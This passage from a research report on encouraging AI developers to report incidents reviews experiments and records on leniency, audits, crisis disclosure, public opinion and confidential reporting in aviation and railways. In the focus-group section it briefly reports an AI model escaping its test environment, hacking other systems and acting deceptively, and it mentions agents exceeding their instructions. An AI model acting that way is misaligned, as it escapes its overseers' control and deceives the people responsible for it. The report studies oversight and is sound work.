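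The students did not all switch from silence to disclosure at the point the theory predicts. When the fine was $2.35, 38 of them disclosed even though silence was cheaper on average, and when it was $0.97 and information was free, 63 kept quiet even though disclosing was cheaper. Different attitudes to risk could explain both groups, and some of the 38 may also have preferred to be honest, but Murphy and Stranlund did not measure risk attitudes or preferences for honesty. We should expect a discount to persuade some developers and not others, even where reporting is clearly cheaper.

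### Leniency when a partner may confess first

Most rich countries now uncover cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices, mainly by offering leniency to members who confess. In a cartel, unlike in the student's accident, at least two parties know about the offense, and each has to worry that another will report it.

*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) tested how much this matters with 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome, who played as pairs of competing sellers over 20 or more rounds. Each seller earned 100 points if both charged the competitive price of 3, and 180 if both charged 9. But if one seller cut the price to 7 while the other stayed at 9, the first earned 296 and the other earned 20. Any pair that discussed prices counted as a cartel.

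The researchers compared four main rules and three variations, and each participant played under only one. Cartels were legal under one of the main rules. Under the other three, a cartel had a 10 percent chance of detection each round, and either member could report it. The fine was 200 points per member. Under plain fines, a member who reported still paid in full. Under leniency, a member who alone reported the cartel paid nothing, and under the reward rule that member also received the partner's fine.

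| Rule | Share of the time that pairs were in a cartel | Share of cartels that a member reported, per round | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartels legal | 96% | – | 4.9 |
| Plain fines | 58% | 9% | 5.3 |
| Leniency | 26% | 51% | 4.8 |
| Reward | 23% | 94% | 4.0 |

Leniency increased reporting more than fivefold and cut the time spent in cartels by more than half, because members could safely betray their partners. Under leniency, 70 percent of the members who undercut their partner also secretly reported the cartel in the same round, compared with almost none under plain fines. Participants could anticipate this, and many chose not to form a cartel.

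The reward rule produced the most reports, but that number is misleading because members seem to have formed many of the cartels to trap the other seller and collect the reward. They reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the first round. Cartels were about as common as under leniency. A scheme that pays people for reporting AI incidents would similarly have to guard against people provoking failures in order to report them.

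Plain fines raised prices slightly. When only one member had broken the agreement, the other reported the cartel 29 percent of the time, even though the reporter also lost 200 points. The threat of being reported apparently kept members loyal to the agreement. In a variation without the option to report, cartel prices in the Rome sessions were 3.6 instead of 5.0. So the option to report can help people keep a secret if reporting hurts both sides and each can threaten the other with it.

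Two earlier experiments, one by Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten and the other by Hinloopen and Soetevent, also found that leniency led to fewer cartels. The three experiments disagree on other points. Rewards did no better than leniency in Apesteguia and colleagues' experiment, where participants played only once. In Hinloopen and Soetevent's, leniency didn't stop convicted cartels from forming again, although it largely did in Stockholm and Rome. Bigoni and colleagues think this second difference arose because their participants could report before the partner discovered the betrayal. Evidence from real cartels is mixed. They cite one study that found more deterrence after the United States made its leniency policy more generous in 1993, and another that found no significant increase after the European Union introduced its own in 1996.

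How far this applies to AI depends on who else knows about the incident. If only the developer knows, it has no partner who might report first, so we can learn little from the cartel results about what it would do. The closest parallel is an incident known to both the developer and a business that uses its model. If a regulator forgave only the first of them to report it, each would have a reason to report quickly. Employees who know about the incident could also report it before the developer does, though they usually risk their jobs by reporting and have no fine to avoid.

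### Self-audits and inspections in Norway

Real companies have more to lose than students, and they can also be mistaken about whether they are breaking a rule. In 2007 Norway's environmental agency began to check about 2,000 importers of goods such as toys and electronics for hazardous substances. It had little idea which of them were breaking the rules, so it chose at random whom to check and how. Telle helped set up the program, and *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle 2012) analyzes the results of 534 checks.

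In 114 of these checks, an official visited the company and filled in a form about its products, its waste and its knowledge of the rules. In the other 420, the company received the same form, filled it in itself and mailed it back. (The agency calls these self-audits, but it ordered them, so they weren't voluntary.) Officials found at least one violation in 54 percent of the visited companies and in 30 percent of those that checked themselves. Because the agency had assigned the two kinds of check at random, the true rate of violations should have been about the same in both groups. The self-audits therefore revealed a little over half of what the visits did. (The paper says they detected violations in 80 percent fewer firms, but its figures give 44 percent fewer. It is the visits that found 80 percent more.)

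The gap doesn't prove that companies lied. Telle points out that some may not have understood the rules, perhaps because they had chosen not to learn them. The agency also recorded only whether there was a violation, not how serious it was, so we can't tell whether companies hid the worst violations.

An AI developer that fills in a regulator's questionnaire is in a similar position to the importers, so the result is a good reason not to assume its answers are complete. The size of the gap is harder to apply to AI. AI developers know their products far better than toy importers know the chemistry of their toys, so ignorance should account for less of what they leave out. But an inspector would also find it harder to do better than the company's staff, because an inspector can have a toy tested but would probably need an AI company's engineers to help find the right log.

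Before the checks began, the agency also sent a random group of importers a letter saying that inspections would become much more frequent. Officials later found violations in 41 percent of the companies that had received the letter and 33 percent of those that hadn't, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Telle mentions similarly disappointing results with taxpayers. In Denmark, letters announcing a 50 or 100 percent chance of an audit had only small effects on what people reported, and in Minnesota such a letter was followed by a sharp fall in the tax that high earners reported.

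These results don't fit well with a theory in which so much depends on the probability of detection. Telle attributes them to the Norwegian agency's practice of normally responding to a first violation with a warning and punishing only companies that then fail to fix it. In the earlier formula, the expected penalty is p × s, so if s is close to zero for a first offense, raising p changes little. Companies then do best by staying uninformed about their own violations and cooperating once they are caught. An AI regulator that forgave every first incident, whether or not the developer had reported it, would create the same incentive, because forgiveness encourages reporting only if developers who stay silent don't get it too.

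Actually being checked had an effect. Officials found violations in 26 percent of the companies they had checked the year before, compared with 41 percent of the others. The improvement was 28 percentage points after a visit and 12 after a self-audit. Even an incomplete self-audit may teach a company about its failings. But most of the follow-up checks were also self-audits, so some companies may only have learned what to write on the form.

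Inspection visits cost more than self-audit forms, so Telle suggests a compromise in which companies hire an outside consultant to carry out or approve their self-audits. The Indian state of Gujarat had already been using a version of this for years, and it was working badly.

### Who pays the auditor in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that are likely to pollute heavily have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year to measure emissions and reports them to the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues sent independent engineers to repeat the measurements at some of the factories soon after the auditors' visits. For dust and soot from boilers, a common air pollutant, the auditors had reported that only 7 percent of factories were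 over the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59 percent were. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed the factory to be within the law.

The auditors had financial reasons to do this. Reporting a violation could lose them the client, and a reputation for leniency would attract more clients. Factories also paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, whereas a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements and made up the numbers.

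The researchers and the regulator randomly divided 473 factories into two groups and changed the rules for one group over two years. They first assigned each factory in that group an auditor at random. Factories could no longer choose a lenient auditor or dismiss an honest one, so a reputation for leniency stopped bringing auditors business. Random assignment alone would not have been enough, because factories could still have negotiated fees below the cost of doing the audit.

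They therefore paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. The fee now covered the cost of the measurements and didn't depend on the results. But an auditor could still have taken the fee without doing the measurements. By the paper's estimate, doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, which was more than the average rise in the fee.

To check the auditors' work, engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. An auditor who invented numbers now risked being caught, and could lose a place in the scheme or even the license to audit, so a factory that wanted a false report would have had to offer a larger bribe. The checks would have been less effective if auditors had not been randomly assigned to factories, because they would still have gained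 from pleasing the factories.

In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. They compared each auditor's readings with the engineers' and paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the more accurate half, 40,000 to the next quarter and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter. The 17,500-rupee gap between the highest and lowest rates was less than an auditor could save by not measuring, so the fear of exclusion probably still mattered.

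Under the new rules, the share of readings that falsely showed compliance fell from 29 percent to roughly 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the fall.

The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced the first three together and had too few factories to test them separately. Reported pollution in the treated group jumped just when the bonus for accuracy began, which is some evidence that the bonus had an effect. This evidence is weaker than the main result because there was no comparison group that had everything except the bonus.

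Pollution also fell in the treated group, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. This was a modest drop compared with the differences between factories, and most of it came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten of the factories. Honest audits gave factories a reason to clean up because a bad report had consequences. The new rules did not stop factories from avoiding the audit altogether, and about 30 percent in both groups filed no report in a typical year.

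India has since taken up part of the idea in national rules that provide for registered auditors whom officials assign at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that independence also requires paying auditors from a common pool and imposing real penalties for false reports, and the Gujarat researchers' reasoning supports this. Policy Circle also notes that nearly one in five posts at the national pollution regulator was vacant in May 2025, which would leave fewer people to act on what honest auditors find.

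For AI, paying auditors from a common pool looks like the easiest of these changes to copy. It ends a developer's control over the auditor's fee, even if there are only a few developers. Random assignment is harder to copy because only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and few outsiders can examine those models. In Gujarat, dozens of audit firms competed for hundreds of factories, so no single factory mattered much to any of them. An AI auditor assigned to a developer one year may depend on that developer's cooperation again the next, or hope for a job there.

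Repeat checks require something definite to measure. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, and the law sets the limit on emissions. In some AI audit work, a second auditor can similarly rerun a fixed test, or reread a random sample of the logs that the first one cleared, provided that both use the same definition of an incident. But if the first auditor concludes that a model has no undiscovered dangerous tendencies, the second has no measurement to repeat. Paying auditors for accuracy would then reward them for the parts of the job that someone can check, and they might neglect the rest.

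The small number of companies also makes it hard to run a similar trial with AI developers. If a regulator put three of six developers under new audit rules, there would be only 20 ways to choose the three. Even if those three turned out to be the most honest, there would be a 1 in 20 chance of that happening by luck. Randomizing within companies would be more informative. A regulator could, for example, have several auditors review different random batches of logs from the same developer, pay some of them a flat fee and others for accuracy, and recheck a fifth of each batch.

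## How messages about reporting are received

The experiments described so far changed what people stood to gain or lose. Researchers can also keep the stakes the same and change only the framing, meaning the words and reasons they use to present a request or fact. Framing could affect whether an engineer reports an incident when asked, and how customers, officials and journalists later judge a company that has admitted one. A developer that expects harsh judgment has less reason to admit an incident.

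### Asking people to report

A company that asks staff to report incidents can tell them that a report helps colleagues avoid the same failure, that they owe honesty to the people a model may harm, that reviewers will probably find the incident anyway, or that most other teams already report. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns relies on the first reason.

Each appeal addresses a different obstacle. An engineer who thinks a near miss is too trivial to mention may respond to the argument about learning, and one who expects nobody to notice may respond to the warning. None of the four does much to reassure an engineer who fears retaliation.

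Warnings have had little effect so far, judging by letters sent to Norwegian importers and Danish taxpayers. But those letters were meant to get people to obey a rule, not to admit breaking one, so they are only indirect evidence about reporting.

Nobody appears to have published a test of reporting messages on AI developers or their staff. The nearest experiment is about AI risk in general. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly gave each of them one of four short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a Wired article used as a baseline. Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as one that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. Their answers moved slightly toward concern, but not by enough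 to rule out chance, and Aschenbrenner's scenario had much the same effect as the Wired article.

Wording may still make a difference, because only 87 of the experts continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, a simple comparison of two texts would reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, and few five-minute texts have an effect that large. The answers to the other questions may be more useful. About 77 percent of the experts already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 percent agreed that safety work often wastes time. If developers' staff hold similar views to these experts, an appeal to duty would mostly tell them what they already believe. But only about a sixth of the sample worked in industry, and only one in ten of the people Field contacted took part.

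Who delivers the message may also matter. In the pilot study *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, 28 machine-learning researchers rated introductions to AI safety. They preferred technical material by fellow researchers and disliked philosophical arguments and an emphasis on fears. A reporting reminder might therefore do better if it came from a respected engineer and described a real near miss. However, the ratings measured whether readers liked a text, agreed with it and found it informative. Commenters also pointed out that the top-rated series spent little time on AI risk, so people may have liked it because it required little of them.

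*The potential of LLM-generated reports in DevSecOps* (2024), which is closer to the daily work of an AI company, asked 23 software engineers whether security reports that described the consequences and likely cost of a flaw motivated them more than their usual alerts did. It has a similar problem, because engineers can honestly say that a message motivates them and still not act on it.

### An experiment on developers' staff

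A large developer could fill this gap by varying the reminders it sends to its staff. It would write one neutral version and four that each add one of the appeals above, and assign them at random. Everything else, including the promises about confidentiality and discipline, would stay the same.

The researchers could plant harmless test cases in the logs that staff normally review, such as a staged record of a model submitting a form without permission. They would know who had opened each case, so they could calculate the share that each group reported. Simply counting reports could mislead, because one group might come across more incidents than another. Reviewers should also grade the real reports without knowing which reminder the author had received, because an appeal that doubles the number of trivial reports may not be very useful.

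The experiment would need a lot of people. If 20 percent of staff who see a planted case report it after the neutral reminder, the researchers would need about 290 people per version, or 1,450 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase to 30 percent. Detecting an increase to 25 percent would take about 1,090 per version. Because colleagues compare emails, it would be safer to give a whole team the same version, but that would require even more people. A single developer might have to test only one or two of the appeals, or pool its results with other companies.

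Messages saying that other teams report their incidents must also be true, which is a problem when few teams do. If only one team in ten has filed a report, saying so may persuade the other nine that not reporting is normal.

Such an experiment would show how incidents reach management, but not whether management discloses them. AI developers have too few senior managers and company lawyers for a similar trial. Researchers could instead give each of them a series of invented incidents and randomly vary the harm, the chance of exposure and the reasons a regulator gives for wanting a report. Sixty people judging ten incidents each would produce 600 decisions. Those decisions would have no consequences, so they would be better evidence of which considerations matter to the participants than of how often they would disclose real incidents.

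### Companies that break their own bad news

When managers decide whether to disclose an incident, they have to guess how people will judge the company. Psychologists study this question under the name "stealing thunder", which means revealing your own failure before someone else does. In *Stealing thunder*, Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) found that people considered an organization in a crisis more credible, and the crisis less severe, when the organization broke the news itself.

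Claeys (2012), in *The Impact of the Content and Timing of Organizational Crisis Communication*, describes an experiment that shows how much people's reactions to a disclosure depend on what the company says. Claeys and Verolien Cauberghe invented a computer hardware company that had committed fraud, and 137 Belgians each read one of four versions of the story. Either the company or the public prosecutor revealed the fraud, and the company either gave only the facts or added an apology. The participants then rated the company's credibility from 1 to 7.

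| Who revealed the fraud | Facts only | Facts and an apology |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 3.29 | 3.41 |
| The prosecutor | 2.58 | 3.41 |

Disclosing first helped a company that didn't apologize, but a company that was exposed and then apologized did just as well. This pattern narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it needs support from other experiments. None of the four companies reached the midpoint of the scale. Almost a quarter of the people who read that the company had come forward didn't notice that it had.

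The result is still relevant to AI developers because lawyers often advise against apologizing, since an apology can invite lawsuits. If early disclosure has the same effect as an apology, a developer can protect its credibility by giving the facts without expressing guilt. This removes only part of the legal risk, however, because the facts can also help someone sue.

Disclosing first helps for several possible reasons. Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Stealing thunder*, mention that we tend to trust people who speak against their own interest. We may also pay less attention to information that its owner volunteers than to information a prosecutor or journalist had to dig up. Fennis and Stroebe (2013), in *Softening the blow*, found support for the first explanation, since companies in their research benefited because consumers saw them as more trustworthy.

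### When coming forward helps less

Nguyen and colleagues ran four studies on how specific a confession has to be to help the confessor. Highly detailed confessions reduced the damage to the confessor's reputation for honesty and to people's overall opinion of the confessor. Vague and moderately detailed ones did not measurably improve overall opinion, even when the researchers combined the studies. This suggests that a developer gains little by announcing that its agents "occasionally exceed their instructions" and would do better to give details, as when the number and months of Anthropic's 20 incomplete visa applications became public. But details are what lawyers and security staff most want to withhold, and the company may not have them in the first days of an incident.

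A company in that position can at least explain how it came to confess. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues tested such explanations in six experiments with 1,573 students in Canada and Spain (*Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, 2024). In the main experiment, students read about a politician whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. They rated his trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 9 on average when an oversight committee revealed the donation, and at 4.75 when he revealed it himself. The average rose to 5.63 if he also explained that he didn't want to break the public's trust, and to 5.73 if he instead described the investigation in which his team had discovered the donation.

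The last figure suggests that developers have a reputational reason to audit themselves, because a company that finds an incident through its own search can give a more favorable account of the discovery than one that learns of it from a customer. But the true account may be unflattering, and Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation won't help much if the confessor came forward because an employee threatened to go to the press.

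The effects were small across all six experiments. Confessing first had a correlation of 0.13 with trustworthiness, which means it accounted for less than 2 percent of the variance in ratings. Its correlation with credibility was 0.09, and in the main experiment that effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The paper also gives 0.13 for the benefit of adding an explanation, but its test results imply roughly half that. The experiments are about individuals, and people may be less forgiving of a company.

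Fennis and Stroebe found that companies benefited from disclosing bad news themselves, rather than having someone else disclose it, only if they didn't already have a good reputation. *Should the shady steal thunder?*, an experiment with 273 Dutch participants, found that a well-regarded company that disclosed its own crisis kept more trust than a poorly regarded one that did the same. These results are compatible, since a poorly regarded company can gain more from coming forward and still end up with less trust. A developer that the public already distrusts may therefore have the most to gain from reporting its own incidents, even if people still trust it less than a well-regarded developer.

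Readers also react to what they think the company is trying to do. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that stealing thunder was effective when participants weren't explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. This is a problem for AI developers because some critics see their warnings about their own products as marketing.

Tone can matter too, depending on the audience and the circumstances. *Implications of Stealing Thunder* (2013) found that a spokesperson who expressed sadness improved an organization's reputation only if the organization had disclosed the crisis itself. In another of Claeys's experiments, 274 Belgians read about a company that had polluted drinking water and then either apologized or denied responsibility. Those who read that the company also treated water in Belgium, and that the same thing could happen there, rated it 3.8 out of 7 if it apologized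 and 3.0 if it denied responsibility. Among those who read that the pollution was in India and couldn't happen in Belgium, ratings didn't differ significantly between the two responses. So the owner of a website that a model has damaged will probably judge a developer's statement more by its substance than the general public will.

### Coming forward compared with staying silent

All the experiments on stealing thunder compare a company that comes forward with one that somebody else exposes. But a developer whose incident nobody has noticed may never be found out. Suppose the Belgian hardware company would have scored 5 for credibility if the fraud had stayed secret (an invented figure, since the experiment didn't include this case). Disclosing the fraud would lower its score by 1.71 points, to 3.29. Staying silent would lower it by 2.42 points if the prosecutor exposed the fraud, and not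 at all otherwise. If credibility were its only concern, the company should disclose only if the chance of exposure was above 71 percent. If it would apologize once exposed, disclosing first would gain it nothing, however likely exposure was.

In the earlier model, stealing thunder makes the publicity from reporting less harmful than the publicity from exposure, but not beneficial. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues also cite evidence that people give more credit to a confession when the information would probably have stayed secret. A developer concerned only with its image is therefore least likely to make the disclosures that would earn the most trust.

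AI failures may also be harder to explain than the frauds and spills in these experiments. A carmaker that admits a defect can usually identify the part and replace it. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), an article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, notes that AI systems behave differently depending on their instructions and surroundings. A developer often can't promise that it has removed the fault, and admitting that uncertainty may alarm readers more than the incident does.

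De Freitas (2025), in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, reports that after one AI system fails, people lose trust in other AI systems, and that they blame a company more if it has overstated what its products can do. A developer that discloses an incident may therefore hurt its rivals too, which gives them a reason to want it to keep quiet. A developer that has advertised its models as safe also has more to lose from disclosing an incident than one that made modest claims.

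### Transparent messages from an AI company

In *The responsibility to inform*, Xu and Dong (2026) tested how potential users of AI respond to a company's openness. They randomly assigned 270 people in the US and 275 in China to read one of two blog posts from an invented company, BrightPathAI. The more transparent post described the company's training data and its product's known limitations, linked to user forums, and named an independent ethics board and a way to appeal. The other was vague and promotional. Participants then answered 12 questions about their readiness to use the product, such as whether they understood its purpose and wanted to learn more.

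The transparent post increased people's readiness to use the product by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale in the US and 1.4 in China, based on adding up the paper's estimates. People who felt they had received substantial information, or that the company held itself accountable, were more ready to use the product. Feeling invited to participate made no significant difference. However, the transparent post combined all these features, so we can't tell which was responsible. The two countries are also hard to compare, because the Chinese sample was younger and 93 percent of it had a degree.

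The Americans rated the vague, promotional post 4.54 out of 7 for transparency, above the midpoint, compared with 5.86 for the detailed one. If customers can't easily tell when information is missing, a company risks less by withholding it.

BrightPathAI disclosed limitations but never admitted that anything had gone wrong. Readiness to use a product also differs from trust in the company, since a person can be ready to use a chatbot while doubting its maker's safety claims. With a small change, the experiment could test self-reporting directly. Some participants would learn of an incident from the company's blog post, some from a journalist, and some not at all. The last group would provide the comparison with silence that the experiment lacked.

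### Real incidents as arguments for regulation

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers some evidence about how the public reacts to a real incident. It describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a message to show how they feel from moment to moment. Engagious, a message-testing firm, was looking for a persuasive case for AI safety rules.

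In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the new script was much more persuasive and that talk of future risks no longer sounded like scaremongering.

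The summary does not give the number of participants, and there was no control group. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. For instance, it acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing. Any of these changes could have contributed to the result, which is plausible but much weaker evidence than a randomized experiment would provide.

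If it is right, it gives developers reasons both to disclose incidents and to be cautious about doing so. An account of a real failure persuades people that the danger is real, and the script then used that concern to argue for regulation. A developer that wants stricter rules for the whole industry may welcome this, but one that opposes them could be giving its opponents their strongest evidence when it reports an incident.

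### Support for a rule and trust in a company

The dial tests covered six policies, including a requirement that AI companies report incidents of concern. Participants supported all six whether or not they worried about future catastrophes, and conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general.

Larger polls have found similar support for related rules. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 US adults in June 2026 and found that 89 percent wanted the law to make AI companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. Just as many supported independent review before release. The disclosure question covered test results, not incidents, so support for mandatory incident reports could differ. Support for disclosure was strongest among people aged 65 and over, 63 percent of whom were strongly in favor, compared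 with 47 percent of those under 30.

Despite these figures, the public may not reward a company for reporting. In the same poll, 43 percent said the rules AI companies had proposed for their industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9 percent said they were mainly designed to protect the public. When asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 30 percent chose the government, 14 percent chose Anthropic, and the rest said they didn't know enough to judge. People may want mandatory disclosure because they don't trust companies to volunteer the truth, and they may be just as suspicious of a company that does.

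Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* did ask about trust, but in connection with a slowdown. In an online survey of 1,000 US adults in August 2026, 72 percent supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully, and 55 percent said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models. So some people supported a slowdown without expecting to trust AI models more. The survey didn't use a random sample, and people are not always good at predicting what would change their minds.

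A legal duty to report could reduce the credit a company gets for reporting. Part of the benefit of disclosing bad news before others do seems to come from the impression that the company acted against its own interest, and readers have less reason to think that if the law required the disclosure. But a duty that applies to every developer also makes an honest developer less likely to look worse than its silent rivals. Researchers could measure the loss of credit by giving all participants the same incident report and telling only half of them that the law required it.

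## Records of confidential reporting in aviation, railways and hospitals

Pilots, train crews and nurses have reported their own mistakes for decades, when the wrong report could end a career. Their records therefore show how people behave when more is at stake than in an experiment. Most of the reporting schemes are non-punitive, meaning people who report honest mistakes go unpunished, though reckless or criminal acts may still have consequences. The best documented is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976.

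### How a pilot reports to NASA

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and flies 500 feet too low, and nothing happens. The pilot can describe the mistake on a form and send it to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and can suspend a pilot's license. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the rules for these reports.

NASA first screens the report. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name attached. Otherwise an analyst may phone the pilot for details, and NASA then deletes anything in the report that could identify the pilot or anyone else involved. The pilot's name is on a separate strip, which NASA stamps with the date and returns to the pilot without keeping a copy.

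The strip is the pilot's proof of filing. The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for reports, and a federal regulation bars it from using them to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes and accidents. But it may still learn of the altitude error in another way, such as from radar, and formally find a violation. The pilot can then produce the strip and will escape a fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

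- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the day they knew or should have known about it.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

In the economists' model, people report when the burden of reporting is smaller than the expected penalty for silence. Here the burden is little more than filling in a form, because a report brings no fine or publicity and doesn't make the FAA any more likely to find out what happened. Even a small chance of being caught is therefore enough to make reporting worthwhile.

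NASA uses the reports to alert organizations that can fix urgent hazards. It also publishes a monthly newsletter with excerpts and keeps a public database of de-identified reports. The program has received more than 2.3 million reports and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026 it received 8,846, over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts. Since it began, the program has issued about one alert for every 280 reports.

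### Why the regulator couldn't run it

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early after its crew misunderstood an instruction. It hit a mountain in Virginia and killed all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

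The FAA responded in 1975 with a reporting program of its own. The program's forms promised no disciplinary action over incidents reported within five days, but pilots still didn't trust it. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, says the program received no reports in its first six months. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, describes a light flow of reports rather than none, but agrees that the program failed.

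Eisenbraun traces the distrust to an earlier FAA study of near midair collisions. From 1968 the agency gave immunity to pilots and controllers who reported one, but many of them came to believe that it manipulated or left out the data they supplied. Pilots had also seen the FAA withdraw that immunity in December 1971. According to the agency's own chronology, quoted in the blog post *FAA History Lesson* (2007), it saw no need to continue because later reports had confirmed its first findings.

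The main airline pilots' union said that the FAA could not be the one to receive reports, and NASA took over in April 1976. NASA received about 400 reports a month at first, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*. Both versions of the system offered immunity, so the change of recipient may have been decisive, but the FAA had also persuaded the main aviation organizations to recommend the new system to their members. It did so partly by agreeing to keep airline names and aircraft makes and models out of the database.

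An AI regulator that both collected reports and imposed fines might likewise have to keep its promises for some years before developers and their staff believed them.

### How much the immunity matters

The original immunity was broader than today's. One report filed within five days of an incident protected everyone involved, including those who hadn't filed. In 1979 the head of the FAA proposed to end this "blanket immunity", arguing that it prevented the agency from enforcing its rules. Pilots' groups protested. Eisenbraun notes that when the reporting system began, the FAA, the aviation community and the system's managers had all considered immunity an absolutely critical incentive. The two sides reached a compromise, and under the present rules each person needs their own proof of filing and a clean five-year record.

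The average rose from about 400 reports a month at the start to 8,841 in 2023, even though the immunity was narrowed. This is only weak evidence that broad immunity was not essential, because much else changed over those decades. There are more flights, people can file online, and airlines can forward copies of reports that staff made to them under other arrangements. The narrower immunity may even have increased the count, because a crew that once needed one report now needs one from each member.

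About 42 percent of the reports have nothing to do with a broken rule, according to AOPA, so the people who filed them had no penalty to avoid. They were presumably trying to get a hazard fixed or to warn colleagues. Immunity may still be important for the other 58 percent, which include mistakes that nobody else would know about. The FAA warns users of the data that some people may report to reduce their culpability, though it considers this increasingly rare.

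### What a rising count means

NASA described the 2023 surge in reports as a sign of a healthy safety culture (AVweb, *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*). That may be right, but the number of reports alone can't show it, and the same limit applies to counts of AI incidents.

Falling report counts are just as ambiguous. After a strike in 1981, the government fired three-quarters of the country's air traffic controllers. The FAA, which collected reports of near midair collisions separately from NASA, then repeatedly cited a decline in these reports as evidence that flying was as safe as before. A consumer group obtained the raw reports and found that many had never reached the database (Moore, 1987, *Aviation Safety*). The FAA later raised its figure for 1984 from 299 to 589. The number had in fact risen every year since 1982.

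In 1985 pilots and crew reported 758 near collisions, but the number of midair collisions was the second lowest in 20 years, so the corrected figures didn't prove that flying had become more dangerous. If a regulator or an AI company's managers treat a low count as an achievement, their staff have a reason to leave reports out of the count.

### Europe's duty to report

In the European Union, Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and other aviation staff to report listed kinds of safety events within 72 hours, usually to their employer, which then has another 72 hours to tell the authorities. Staff can report anything else voluntarily.

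The regulation that imposes this duty also protects people who report. Employers may not penalize staff over what they report, and governments should not prosecute inadvertent violations that they know about only from a report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. Employers must also analyze the reports and act on what they find.

For pilots, the main difference from the American system is that failing to report can be an offense in the EU. The EU also places duties on the company, which NASA's system does not. But when a mistake leaves no trace, the EU still depends on the pilot's willingness to report it. The duty to report and the protection for those who do were introduced together, so we can't tell from the number of reports which one is responsible for them.

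### Train crews who report close calls

American railroads have tested a similar system more carefully. In the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, railroad employees send reports to a neutral body, now NASA, which removes identifying details and passes the reports to a team of workers, managers and a government inspector at the railroad. The team then proposes fixes. The system protects the employee from discipline by the railroad, and the railroad from sanctions by its regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration.

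*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed the first four sites, at two freight and two passenger railroads, for about five years each. Readers can't tell from the published results which site was which.

| Site | Monthly reports per 100 employees | Change in derailments | After the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37, later 0.87 | 41% fewer caused by human error | Left |
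| 2 | 0.75, later 0.45 | 30% fewer caused by damaged switches | Stayed |
| 3 | 0.57, later 0.80 | 20% fewer in the yard (could be chance) | Stayed |
| 4 | 3.10 | No effect | Left |

The clearest account of how reporting prevented accidents comes from Site 2. Crews sometimes damaged a switch by driving a train through it when it was set the wrong way. To avoid punishment, they would try to repair it themselves, often badly, and the next train could derail. Once the reporting system protected them from discipline, they told a supervisor, who sent a qualified mechanic. Derailments of this kind averaged 0.56 a month in months when crews reported damaged switches to the system and 0.80 in other months.

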